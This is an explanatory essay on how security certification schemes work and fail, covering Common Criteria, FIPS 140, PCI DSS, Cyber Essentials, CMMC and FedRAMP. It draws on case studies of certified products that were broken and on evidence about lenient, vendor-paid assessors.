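Young's slides put the cost of an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and its duration at four to six months. For EAL4, they give $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. The slides give no source for these figures, so they are best read as rough guides. Sun and colleagues report an average of about $250,000 and six months to a year for more recent certifications. Their total includes the vendor's staff, consultants, laboratory fees and any fee to the certifying body. Oracle, the database company, claimed in its advertising after 2001 that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment, but it had an obvious reason to choose a large number.

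Part of the variation arises because laboratories and vendors measured different periods. According to GAO, laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate to the day they received it. Laboratory officials said that vendors needed about six months on average to complete the required documents before testing could begin. A vendor that kept its documents up to date could get later evaluations done faster and more cheaply. This favoured companies that had been through the process before, while a small newcomer had to pay for an evaluation before it had sold anything to a government.

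### FIPS 140 and cryptographic modules

The Common Criteria left out cryptographic algorithms, so buyers needed another check on the components that encrypt data and store the keys. The main one was FIPS 140, an American standard under which NIST had run a scheme since 1994. The standard applies to cryptographic modules, which range from software libraries to the tamper-resistant processors in which banks keep their keys. As under the Common Criteria, independent laboratories do the testing, but they use one fixed set of requirements, so a vendor can't write a security target that leaves out the difficult parts.

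FIPS 140 has four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection. Level 1 requires little more than production-quality components and approved algorithms. At level 2, tampering must leave visible traces, for instance on a seal. At level 3, the module must resist attempts to get at the keys inside, and at level 4 it must detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys. Sun and colleagues report that certification costs more than $50,000 per module and takes up to a year.

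*Assurance and Sustainability* identifies a large gap between the top two levels, 3 and 4. A vendor could reach level 3 by setting the circuit in epoxy resin, which an attacker could sometimes scrape off with a knife. Level 4 was so hard to reach that only a few devices achieved it. Many vendors built something in between and called it "level 3.5", a grade the standard does not include.

The larger limitation was that a FIPS 140 certificate for a bank's processor covered the protected module but not the banking applications that ran on it. IBM's 4758 processor had the highest rating for physical tamper resistance, yet researchers broke it easily by attacking the software it was running. The rating was accurate but irrelevant to their attack, which did not require getting through the casing. A bank that wanted to know whether its customers' PINs were safe needed both the module and the applications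 examined.

### What GAO found in 2006

From July 2002, US federal policy required commercial security products bought for national security systems to pass a Common Criteria or FIPS 140 evaluation, with some exceptions. The number of products that had completed evaluation under NIAP, the US scheme, rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, when another 142 were being evaluated.

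GAO interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials, and surveyed 24 federal agencies. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Eleven said having evaluated products available helped them decide what to buy, and nine said they got thorough and accurate documentation. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved the way they developed products.

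According to NIAP officials, laboratories also found software flaws in nearly every product, and an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found documentation errors in all 90 products it had examined. These reports are evidence that private laboratories did substantive work, but they came from people who ran or worked in the scheme, and a count of fixes does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the laboratory missed. A vendor could also avoid having to fix a flaw by removing the affected feature from the scope of the evaluation, even though customers might still use that feature.

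Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and buyers had made the same complaint under the Orange Book. Private laboratories had not removed the government bottleneck either, because NIAP still reviewed their work. About ten of its reviewers left in fiscal year 2005, and replacements took one to two years to train. Meanwhile, five to seven new products entered evaluation every month.

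GAO's most important finding was that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found or the fixes that followed. Its officials said the laboratories had this data but had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. GAO thought NIAP could publish summary figures without exposing any vendor's secrets, and recommended that it consider doing so. Under the Orange Book, the government's evaluators had seen the flaws themselves, but once vendors became the laboratories' clients, the public body responsible for the scheme no longer had the data to judge whether it worked.

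### Does conformance show that a product is secure?

Even without data on results, one can assess the standard's logic. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) examined the reasoning from the required evidence to the conclusion users want to draw, which is that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise the risk to whatever it protects.

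They first turned the 2009 edition's assurance requirements into a diagram of claims, each supported by smaller claims or by a piece of evidence. Graydon then criticised the diagram step by step, looking for hidden assumptions, vague terms, fallacies and evidence that the standard did not require but a developer could reasonably have supplied. He found 173 possible problems. Finally, they compared each one with the standard's text and discarded 52, which left 121. Sixty of these concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague wording.

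The source code that evaluators study may not match the program that customers receive. From EAL4 up, developers must supply code detailed enough to produce the product without further design decisions, but this does not show that they built the product from that code. At EAL6 and EAL7, evaluators must check that the production procedure yields the product supplied for testing, though they might miss subtle differences. Graydon and Kelly suggest that developers automatically record how they build each version, which would be practical even at lower levels.

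Another problem is that tests at EAL5 and above have to touch every module of the security-related code but can leave much of a module's code unexecuted. By comparison, the aviation software standard DO-178B requires tests to execute every statement even in some less critical software, and tools that measure this are easy to obtain.

The justification for the assurance level is weaker still. A security target has to explain why its author chose particular assurance requirements, but under the companion manual for evaluators, any explanation is acceptable as long as it does not obviously contradict the rest of the document. A vendor can therefore choose a level because it is affordable, and the evaluators have no duty to object that the risk calls for more. The explanation might mislead a buyer into thinking that someone has judged the requirements adequate for the product's intended use.

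Some of the 121 problems matter less in practice. Graydon and Kelly object that the standard does not define "basic" or "moderate" attack potential, but they deliberately analysed it without the companion manual, which contains a scoring method. Graydon's background was in high-integrity software rather than security, and both acknowledge having no objective way to show how serious any problem is. They also accept that experienced evaluators might apply a flawed standard well. They analysed the standard's logic and did not test certified products, so their work cannot show that those products were insecure. It does show that an evaluator could follow every rule and still leave out evidence that the conclusion depends on. Buyers who want that evidence can ask for it without waiting for a new edition, because the Criteria allow profile writers to add requirements that are not in the catalogue.

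## 2002 to 2013: Certified products that failed, and why

Graydon and Kelly looked for gaps in the Common Criteria by reading the standard, while others found gaps by breaking products that had passed an evaluation. Three cases that came to light between 2003 and 2010 are documented well enough to trace what the evaluators examined, what broke and why they missed it.

### Windows 2000

Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) said the evaluation had taken years and millions of dollars, and had covered more real-world uses than the evaluation of any other operating system.

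Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, and the contractor SAIC's laboratory carried it out. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), SAIC installed the system in five configurations, ran Microsoft's automated tests on all of them, and added its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were weak. The certificate applied to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one later fix.

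SAIC judged the system against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which carried the Orange Book's C2 requirements over into the Common Criteria. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It is meant to protect against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, and explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It lists no threats, and derives its objectives from three general policies, such as that only authorised people may use the system. It also assumes that every other computer the system communicates with is under the same management, which was not true of an office PC used to browse the web.

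In July 2003 Microsoft (2003) disclosed a critical flaw in the service that lets one Windows computer run a program on another. The service was on by default and did not check incoming messages properly, so anyone who could connect to it could take complete control of the machine by sending a malformed message, even without an account. In August CERT/CC (2003), an American centre that issues warnings about attacks, reported that a worm called Blaster was spreading through the flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* (2003) counted more than 150,000 infected machines but did not separate Windows 2000 from other versions.

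Microsoft's bulletin lists Windows 2000 as affected and offers the patch for Service Pack 3, so the certified build almost certainly had the flaw. The bulletin does not mention the certificate.

The profile's assumptions explain part of the failure. Microsoft wrote in its bulletin that the service, in its usual form, was not intended for hostile environments such as the internet, and the profile did not cover such environments. But Microsoft also warned that the service would normally be reachable on a company's internal network. NIAP's report, unlike the profile, included the possibility that users might try to bypass the security controls. An employee could therefore have used this flaw inside the kind of network that the certificate did cover. It is debatable whether that counts as a "casual" attempt, but the assumptions alone do not excuse missing the flaw.

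The other part of the explanation is how deeply the evaluators looked. Shapiro, who was developing a competing research operating system at Johns Hopkins University, compared EAL4 in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* to an audit in which the accountant confirms that the paperwork is complete but never checks the numbers. Shapiro thought Microsoft had spent millions to show that Windows 2000 met inadequate requirements. But Shapiro went too far in writing that EAL4 does not require evaluators to examine the software at all. Hughes (2002) quoted the official description in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, and it includes analysis of part of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft exaggerated in the other direction when it advertised "exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Evaluators who study only part of a large operating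 system can easily miss one unchecked message.

Shapiro conceded that Microsoft may have had no better option, because no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time.

### Two PIN terminals

The PIN terminals that APACS, the British banks' trade association, described as "Common Criteria evaluated" had a more demanding profile but still failed. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two widely used models online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed an evaluation for Visa, and the Ingenico had also passed APACS's.

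Visa accepted a terminal if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if inserting a PIN-stealing bug would set off an alarm, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. The APACS profile also required resistance to such bugs.

The manufacturers had put real effort into tamper protection. Opening the Ingenico's case released a switch that raised an alarm, and a mesh of fine wires inside the circuit board detected drilling from behind. The Dione's processor and keypad were set together in resin. These measures protected the banks' and shops' cryptographic keys fairly well, but not the customer's PIN. The terminal sent the PIN to the card unencrypted, along a wire that also carried a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. Anyone who tapped that wire could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it with the PIN in cash machines that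 did not read chips.

On the Ingenico, the data line could be reached from the expansion-card compartment at the back. The designers had left holes one millimetre wide through the circuit board there, and a bent paperclip pushed through one touched the line. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. With practice, either tap took minutes. For a BBC programme, the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

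Neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions, so the evaluators were wrong to pass them. Drimer and colleagues suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could have met them. They describe an attack, which they had not built, in which a thin circuit hidden inside the card slot would bypass every tamper sensor. If they are right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every cheap, compact terminal on the market.

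Dividing the work made the weakness harder to see. Someone who had helped design a closely related product told the researchers that its individual parts met or exceeded industry best practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how their parts contributed to the security of the whole. The banks, not the terminal makers, made the decision that exposed the PIN. They issued cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, which saved them perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts.

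### "Evaluated" but not "certified"

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to everyone responsible. They asked for the evaluation reports and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories would lose their licences. Ingenico did not answer the questions, Visa did not acknowledge the letter, and Verifone, which by then owned Dione, pointed to the other organisations.

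APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers had described and that criminals had simpler methods. It would not name the country that had licensed the laboratory, and it wrote that it knew of no credible evaluation method, in security or any other field, that made evaluation reports public.

GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, contradicted this. Reports on certified products have to be public, it replied, as a condition of mutual recognition between countries. But this rule did not apply to the Ingenico, because no government body had certified it. GCHQ would object if someone falsely called a product "certified", but anyone was free to call a product "evaluated". (The official website added to the confusion by listing certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products".)

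APACS said that the national body that had licensed the laboratory was responsible for disciplining it, but refused to name that body. GCHQ could argue that the failure did not count against its own scheme, because under that scheme official certifiers would have checked the laboratory's work. This is a fair defence of certification, but shopkeepers and cardholders had been given the Common Criteria name without that check. Drimer and colleagues suggested that the certifying bodies register the name as a trademark and defend it as vigorously as banks defend their own trademarks.

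### Encrypted USB drives

At the end of 2009, the German security company SySS found a way into several brands of encrypted USB drive. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists affected SanDisk and Verbatim models with FIPS 140-2 certificates but describes Kingston's as uncertified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the affected drives, including Kingston's, were certified at level 2.

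The drives encrypted their contents with AES, a strong standard algorithm, and SySS did not break it. The weakness was in the Windows program that checked the password. If the password was right, the program sent the drive a message to unlock itself, and this message was the same for every password. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory so that it always sent the message. Anyone who found a lost drive could then read it without the password.

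NIST first responded that the fault appeared to lie in the software that authorised decryption, not in the cryptographic module it had certified. When Route Fifty reported the story, NIST was considering changes to its process and had not revoked the certificates. Its distinction is partly right, because the password program ran on the user's computer. But the drive also accepted an unlocking message that did not depend on the password, so it was not really checking who was using it. Buyers who chose a certified drive to protect their data in case of loss had no protection against someone with SySS's tool.

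Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, blamed a misunderstanding that vendors encourage. Buyers think a level 2 certificate means the product is secure, but the level requires much less than that.

SanDisk and Verbatim issued software fixes, and Kingston recalled its drives. *Programmed Insecurity* (Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber, 2011) describes how SySS broke a Trek Technology drive that was advertised as using AES encryption but had the same kind of flaw. The drive stored its own password. The first eight characters were in a trivial code, with the key stored beside them, and the remaining six were in plain text. Testing the encryption hardware alone would not have revealed either mistake.

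### What had changed since the Ware Report

Murdoch and colleagues compared failures like these with the advice that Ware's task force had given in 1970. The task force had warned against combining certified and uncertified parts, because it was unsure whether tests could show that the boundary between them was sound. The USB drives and IBM's 4758 bank processor both had this problem, and researchers broke the 4758 through its uncertified software.

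The processor held long keys of 112 bits, each made of two 56-bit halves. Its software would release a long key only in encrypted form, locked with another long key. It also supported short 56-bit keys, for compatibility with older systems. An attacker could proceed as follows:

1. Have the processor generate two short keys, and find each by trying every possibility. In 2001 this took two days.
2. Present the two short keys to the processor as the halves of one long key, which the software accepted.
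3. Ask for the bank's other long keys, locked with this one, and unlock them.

Guessing a long key directly could take 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, far more than is feasible, but guessing two short keys takes at most 2 × 2<sup>56</sup>.

Murdoch and colleagues also pointed out that certification under the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria covers designs but not installations, which Ware's task force had wanted certified. Card companies such as Visa do some checks of installations but keep the results private.

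Secrecy had mattered less in Ware's setting, where one agency would commission the examination and suffer from any mistakes in it. In a payment system, banks, card companies, vendors and customers share the risk, and the people who lose money may never see the report. Murdoch and colleagues therefore wanted the reports published. They also suggested recertifying terminals when criminals become more capable, as well as when a certificate expires.

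### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Forum shopping, in which a sponsor chooses the certifier most likely to say yes, may help explain why later schemes departed from Ware's advice in ways that favoured vendors. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, describes the process in three stages. First, the sponsor picks a certifier and may also offer buyers a concession, such as a lower price. The certifier then examines the product and decides whether to endorse it, giving some weight to the interests of both buyers and the sponsor. Finally, buyers, who know how far the certifier favours sponsors, decide whether to adopt the product.

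As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a product could be worth anything from −$100 to +$60 to a buyer, with all values equally likely. It is worth −$20 on average, so nobody will buy it uncertified. A strict certifier endorses only products worth at least $0, which gives the sponsor a 37.5% chance of passing. A more lenient one endorses everything above −$60. The products it endorses are worth $0 on average, so buyers are just willing to buy them, and the sponsor's chance of passing doubles to 75%. If the certifier were any more lenient, buyers would ignore it. The sponsor therefore picks the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe, and buyers gain nothing on average.

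If the product looks $10 worse from the start, with values from −$110 to +$50, buyers will trust only a certifier that rejects everything below −$50, and the chance of passing falls to 62.5%. Sponsors of doubtful products therefore need stricter certifiers or must make larger concessions.

Competition between certifiers can raise standards in this model, because sponsors who need to convince sceptical buyers have a reason to choose a strict certifier. But this works only if buyers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones. If they can't, sponsors gain nothing by choosing a strict one, and competition lowers standards. The Common Criteria came closer to the second case. Buyers saw the same EAL whichever laboratory had done the work, and APACS would not reveal the laboratory's name. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because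 of them. These laboratories had a stake in the matter, but the model predicts what they describe.

Governments were supposed to prevent this by supervising the laboratories, but they had interests of their own. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that a French proposal was insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could not challenge the evaluation without damaging confidence in its own laboratories, and it let the proposal through. The promoters of a national medical database in Iceland likewise chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate their security target.

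No laboratory is known to have lost its licence, which fits this account but does not prove it, since a certifying body might correct a weak laboratory quietly. Drimer and colleagues proposed that the certifying body pay anyone who found a vulnerability in an evaluated product on which the public has to rely, with a reward of $10,000 if the product had passed at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. This would give the certifying body a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories.

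### The certificate as a liability shield

In Lerner and Tirole's model, buyers want to know whether a product is good. Ross Anderson argues that many organisations instead want a certificate to avoid blame. When a bank cites a certificate against a customer who disputes a withdrawal, the certificate only has to persuade the court. A lenient evaluation may do that as well as a thorough one and costs less, so the bank has no reason to demand better.

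A member of Drimer's group had seen expert witnesses for the banking industry rely on a terminal being "certified" in a court case that was still ongoing. Drimer and colleagues also observed that Common Criteria evaluations seemed most common where one party operates a system and others bear the losses when it fails.

Protection from liability may also make the operator careless. Anderson and Fuloria report that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards, and they blame the rise on banks having passed losses on to customers and shops. The increase alone doesn't prove this, because criminals were also finding new ways to use stolen card data abroad.

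There is a reasonable case for treating certificates as evidence of care. A bank cannot take apart every terminal it buys, so a careful bank would ask a competent outsider to do it. But this argument holds only if the outsider is competent and independent, and customers cannot check that if the report is secret.

European law gave electronic signatures a presumption of validity if they were made with certified devices. Anyone who bought such a device could therefore be liable, without limit, for any signature that appeared to come from it. Businesses and consumers mostly avoided this liability by declining to buy the devices, whereas cardholders could not choose which terminal a shop used.

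### When a seal is a bad sign

Certified products can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, which makes the certificate misleading. TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spyware and spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sealed sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

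Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A well-known and honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that plans to install spyware has more to gain from looking respectable, and if the certifier checks little, the site can buy the seal without changing its behaviour. The seal then attracts the sites it should exclude. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have become more suspicious on seeing the seal, although about 95% of sealed sites were still fine.

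Sites that seek seals might differ from others in innocent ways, such as selling things or collecting personal data, so Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only. The difference remained. A second objection is that TRUSTe assessed privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of bad behaviour, so a site could honestly earn the seal and still get a bad rating. This weakens the case against TRUSTe's assessors, but it does not help the visitor, who took the seal as a sign that the site was safe.

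Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, and found that the sites carrying it were slightly more trustworthy than average. Adverse selection therefore depends on whether the certifier makes the seal hard enough for bad applicants to get.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

These cases can't show what would happen if vendors stopped choosing and paying their evaluators. The best evidence comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

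Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed several rules together:

- The experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
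- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain by incompetence. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the worst polluters cut the most.

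The experiment supports the general claim that inspectors report more favourably when the inspected company chooses and pays them, and that new rules can change this. It does not show which of the new rules mattered most, because the factories got them as a package. Its percentages do not apply to security laboratories, which might be more or less honest than Gujarat's auditors were.

Back-checks would also be harder in security. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare the two numbers, but a security evaluation takes months, and two honest laboratories may find different flaws. A missed flaw therefore does not show that the first laboratory was dishonest. A back-check could still catch a laboratory that skipped required tests or passed a product that plainly failed them.

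Assigning laboratories at random would not have changed the Windows 2000 profile's assumption of a friendly network, or extended the FIPS 140 evaluation to the USB drives' password program. It might have helped with the PIN terminals, which passed despite failing the written requirements, but only if an honest laboratory had been free to reject every terminal on the market.

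## 2004 to 2026: Certifying organisations instead of products

A tamper-proof PIN terminal doesn't protect customers if the shop then keeps their card numbers in an unprotected database. In 2004 the large card companies agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS, for how any business that handles card data must protect it. Similar schemes for certifying organisations followed for cloud services, government suppliers and small firms.

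A certificate of this kind does not go out of date each time a vendor releases a new version of its product. But an organisation is harder to assess than a PIN terminal, which stays the same while a laboratory studies it. A company hires people, buys software and changes its network every week. Its assessor sees a sample of records and machines, and depends on the company to explain what else exists.

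### Six schemes

| Scheme | Who sets the controls | Who assesses | Who pays | What becomes public | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (2004) | The card companies' council | The merchant itself and a scanning company; an auditor for the largest merchants | Merchant | Usually nothing; reports go to the merchant's bank | Scans quarterly, audits yearly |
| ISO 27001 (2005) | International standards bodies, but the company selects from their list | Accredited certification body | Company | The certificate and its scope | Every three years, with yearly checks |
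| SOC 2 (2011) | The American accountants' institute sets broad criteria; management describes its own controls | Accounting firm | Company | Usually nothing; customers see the report in confidence | Usually yearly |
| FedRAMP (2011) | US government | Private assessor, then government reviewers | Cloud provider | A listing in an online marketplace | Yearly, with reports in between |
| Cyber Essentials (2014) | UK government | Certification body, which reviews the company's answers and, for the "Plus" level, tests its machines | Company | The certificate | Yearly |
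| CMMC (2020) | US Defense Department | The contractor itself, a private assessor or government staff, depending on the level | Contractor | Nothing; results go into a government database | Self-assessments yearly at the lowest level; otherwise every three years |

Organisations normally pay for their own assessments, as vendors do for product evaluations. The schemes differ more in who decides what the assessor checks. PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials have fixed lists of requirements. ISO 27001 certifies a management system, in which the company identifies its risks, selects controls for them, and justifies leaving out any control on the standard's list. The company also chooses the scope, which might be the whole company or a single data centre.

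SOC 2 leaves even more to the company. Suppose its managers write that they close the accounts of departing staff within one day. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether this control was suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether it worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The accountant might pick 25 people who left and compare their last day with the day their accounts closed. A company that allows itself a week could get an equally clean report if the accountant accepts that a week satisfies the institute's criteria, so customers have to read the report to learn which limit the company set.

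### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Larger merchants face closer examination under PCI DSS. Every merchant answers a questionnaire about itself and has a company scan its website remotely. On-site audits, in which an assessor inspects configurations and interviews staff, are only for merchants with more than a million card transactions a year, and most online shops handle far fewer.

To test how much a scan reveals, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 security flaws and ordered scans like any other customer (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). Six flaws, such as storing the security codes from customers' cards, could not be detected from outside. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before passing.

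The researchers tested six services, which cost roughly $240 to $3,000 a year. The council had approved four of them. After the first scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan to get the shop certified.

The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. The shop still had between 7 and 25 flaws when it passed, or between 7 and 18 counting only the approved services. Even the strictest service certified the shop while its two login pages let an attacker send commands to the database, which is among the best-known flaws in web software. All seven flaws that service left were on the list of flaws a merchant must fix.

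The limits of remote scanning explain some of these results. The services evidently made an effort, each sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four scanners designed specifically for testing websites did little better, and only one of them found either of the login flaws.

Technical difficulty does not explain the other failures. All six services noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet. Under the council's guidelines this should have meant automatic failure, but four certified the shop anyway. Rahaman and colleagues found that five of the six services (all six, according to the paper's abstract) broke the guidelines by letting detected flaws pass. Merchants who want to pass can choose among dozens of approved companies, so those companies have an obvious commercial reason to be lenient, although the experiment did not investigate motives.

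Leniency of this kind would be fairly easy to catch. The council already tests scanning companies on a test site before approving them, and a scan takes hours, while a product evaluation takes months. The council could order scans under a false name, as the researchers did, and compare the results with the site's known flaws.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of the sites, and two or more on 43%. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm this. Much of the 86% figure comes from one fairly technical flaw, a missing check on scripts loaded from other sites, which affected 63%. More serious flaws were less common. 14% of the sites could send sensitive information unencrypted, 5% exposed their database to the internet, and none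 still used the default database password.

### Compliant until the breach

Large merchants get an on-site audit, but these audits have not prevented large breaches. In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues note that Target was marked as compliant with PCI DSS. Its chief executive said the company had been certified that September, about two months before the theft.

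The breach of Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, led to a sharper dispute over what such a certification had meant. Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008 and announced in January 2009 that intruders had been collecting card data from its network. US prosecutors later put the number of cards at about 130 million. In March 2009 Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found to have been compliant at the time of its breach. Heartland's chief executive blamed the assessors and called their audits worthless.

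Both could have been partly right. A company can pass in April and let its defences slip by June, in which case the assessor did nothing wrong. But Visa's statement is weak evidence for the standard, because investigators judged compliance after they knew about the breach. PCI DSS has 12 requirements, divided into 79 narrower items, and a determined investigator can probably find one that a large company was not meeting on a given day. The finding also affected who paid, since Visa offered to protect companies from fines if they were compliant when the breach happened.

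A bank or cardholder needs to know how often compliant companies suffer breaches compared with similar non-compliant companies. Nobody can make that comparison if a breach is enough to strip a company of its compliant status, because each company's status must be settled before anyone knows whether it will be breached.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Insurers can make something close to this comparison for Cyber Essentials, because some small British companies get free cyber insurance with their certificate. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, cites 2022 data showing that organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy and no certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that oversees the scheme's technical side, now gives a figure of 92%, which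 it attributes to the provider of the free insurance. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister cited the 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

The figure does not prove that, because companies that get certified may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification has no effect, and that careful companies make 1 claim per 1,000 policies while careless ones make 10. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, certified companies will average 1.9 claims per 1,000 policies and uncertified ones 8.2, which is a 77% lower rate for the certified companies.

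However, self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole reported difference. In this example it could not produce a gap above 90%, even if every certified company were careful and every uncertified one careless. Many companies also get certified for reasons unrelated to caution. In Pye Tait's survey, the most common main reason, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it. Certification therefore seems likely to have some real benefit, but nobody can tell from the claims data how large it is.

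Pye Tait's own evidence is mostly opinion. The firm surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. It did not try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of successful attacks, because these may be rare and victims may not report them. Of the certified group, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls had improved their protection against common threats. But they also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If they are right, the scheme changed little. The evaluators suspect they are overconfident, in which case they may also have overestimated how much the controls improved their protection.

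The respondents were not a random sample either. The survey depended on certification bodies to forward it to their customers, and some may not have done so.

### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

American defence contractors show what can happen without outside checks. By the end of 2017, those that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard, but nobody routinely checked whether they did. A contractor that fell short could still satisfy the rules by writing a plan to close the gaps. Contractors that had spent money to meet the requirements therefore had to compete on price with others that had only written a plan.

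In 2018 American officials said that Chinese government hackers had stolen plans for a submarine-launched missile from a Navy contractor. The next year, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently take basic steps such as enforcing strong passwords and requiring a second check at login.

The department responded with CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The first version, from 2020, would have required an outside assessment of every contractor, including small suppliers that handled no sensitive information. After complaints about the cost, the department scaled the scheme back in 2021. Contractors with only routine contract information now assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Many of those with more sensitive information need an assessment by a private assessor every three years, and government staff assess contractors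 on the most critical programmes. A senior company official must also affirm compliance every year, which makes false claims easier to prosecute.

CMMC began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and the department scheduled wider use of private assessors for November 2026. It is too soon to tell whether the programme prevents thefts. Contractors still choose and pay their private assessors, so the commercial tie between them remains.

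### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP had used private assessors from the start, and added government reviewers to check their work. The scheme was supposed to spare US agencies from each vetting the same cloud service. Once a service had its authorisation, FedRAMP's word for a certificate, any agency could rely on it. In 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors to report how this had worked for GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data.

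A private assessor examined GCC High, and the Justice Department then did its own review and adopted the service in early 2020. When FedRAMP's staff began their review that April, they asked for diagrams showing where data travelled and where along the route it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. According to ProPublica, they never got the detail they wanted, though Amazon and Google routinely supplied it.

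Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the full picture either, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to criticise a client in an official report. The warnings were useful, but the need for them implies that the official reports may be incomplete. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the firm losing its accreditation.

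In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High and told the company it would have to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new team took up the review in 2024, finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Agencies had been free to use the product during the review, and the team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using it.

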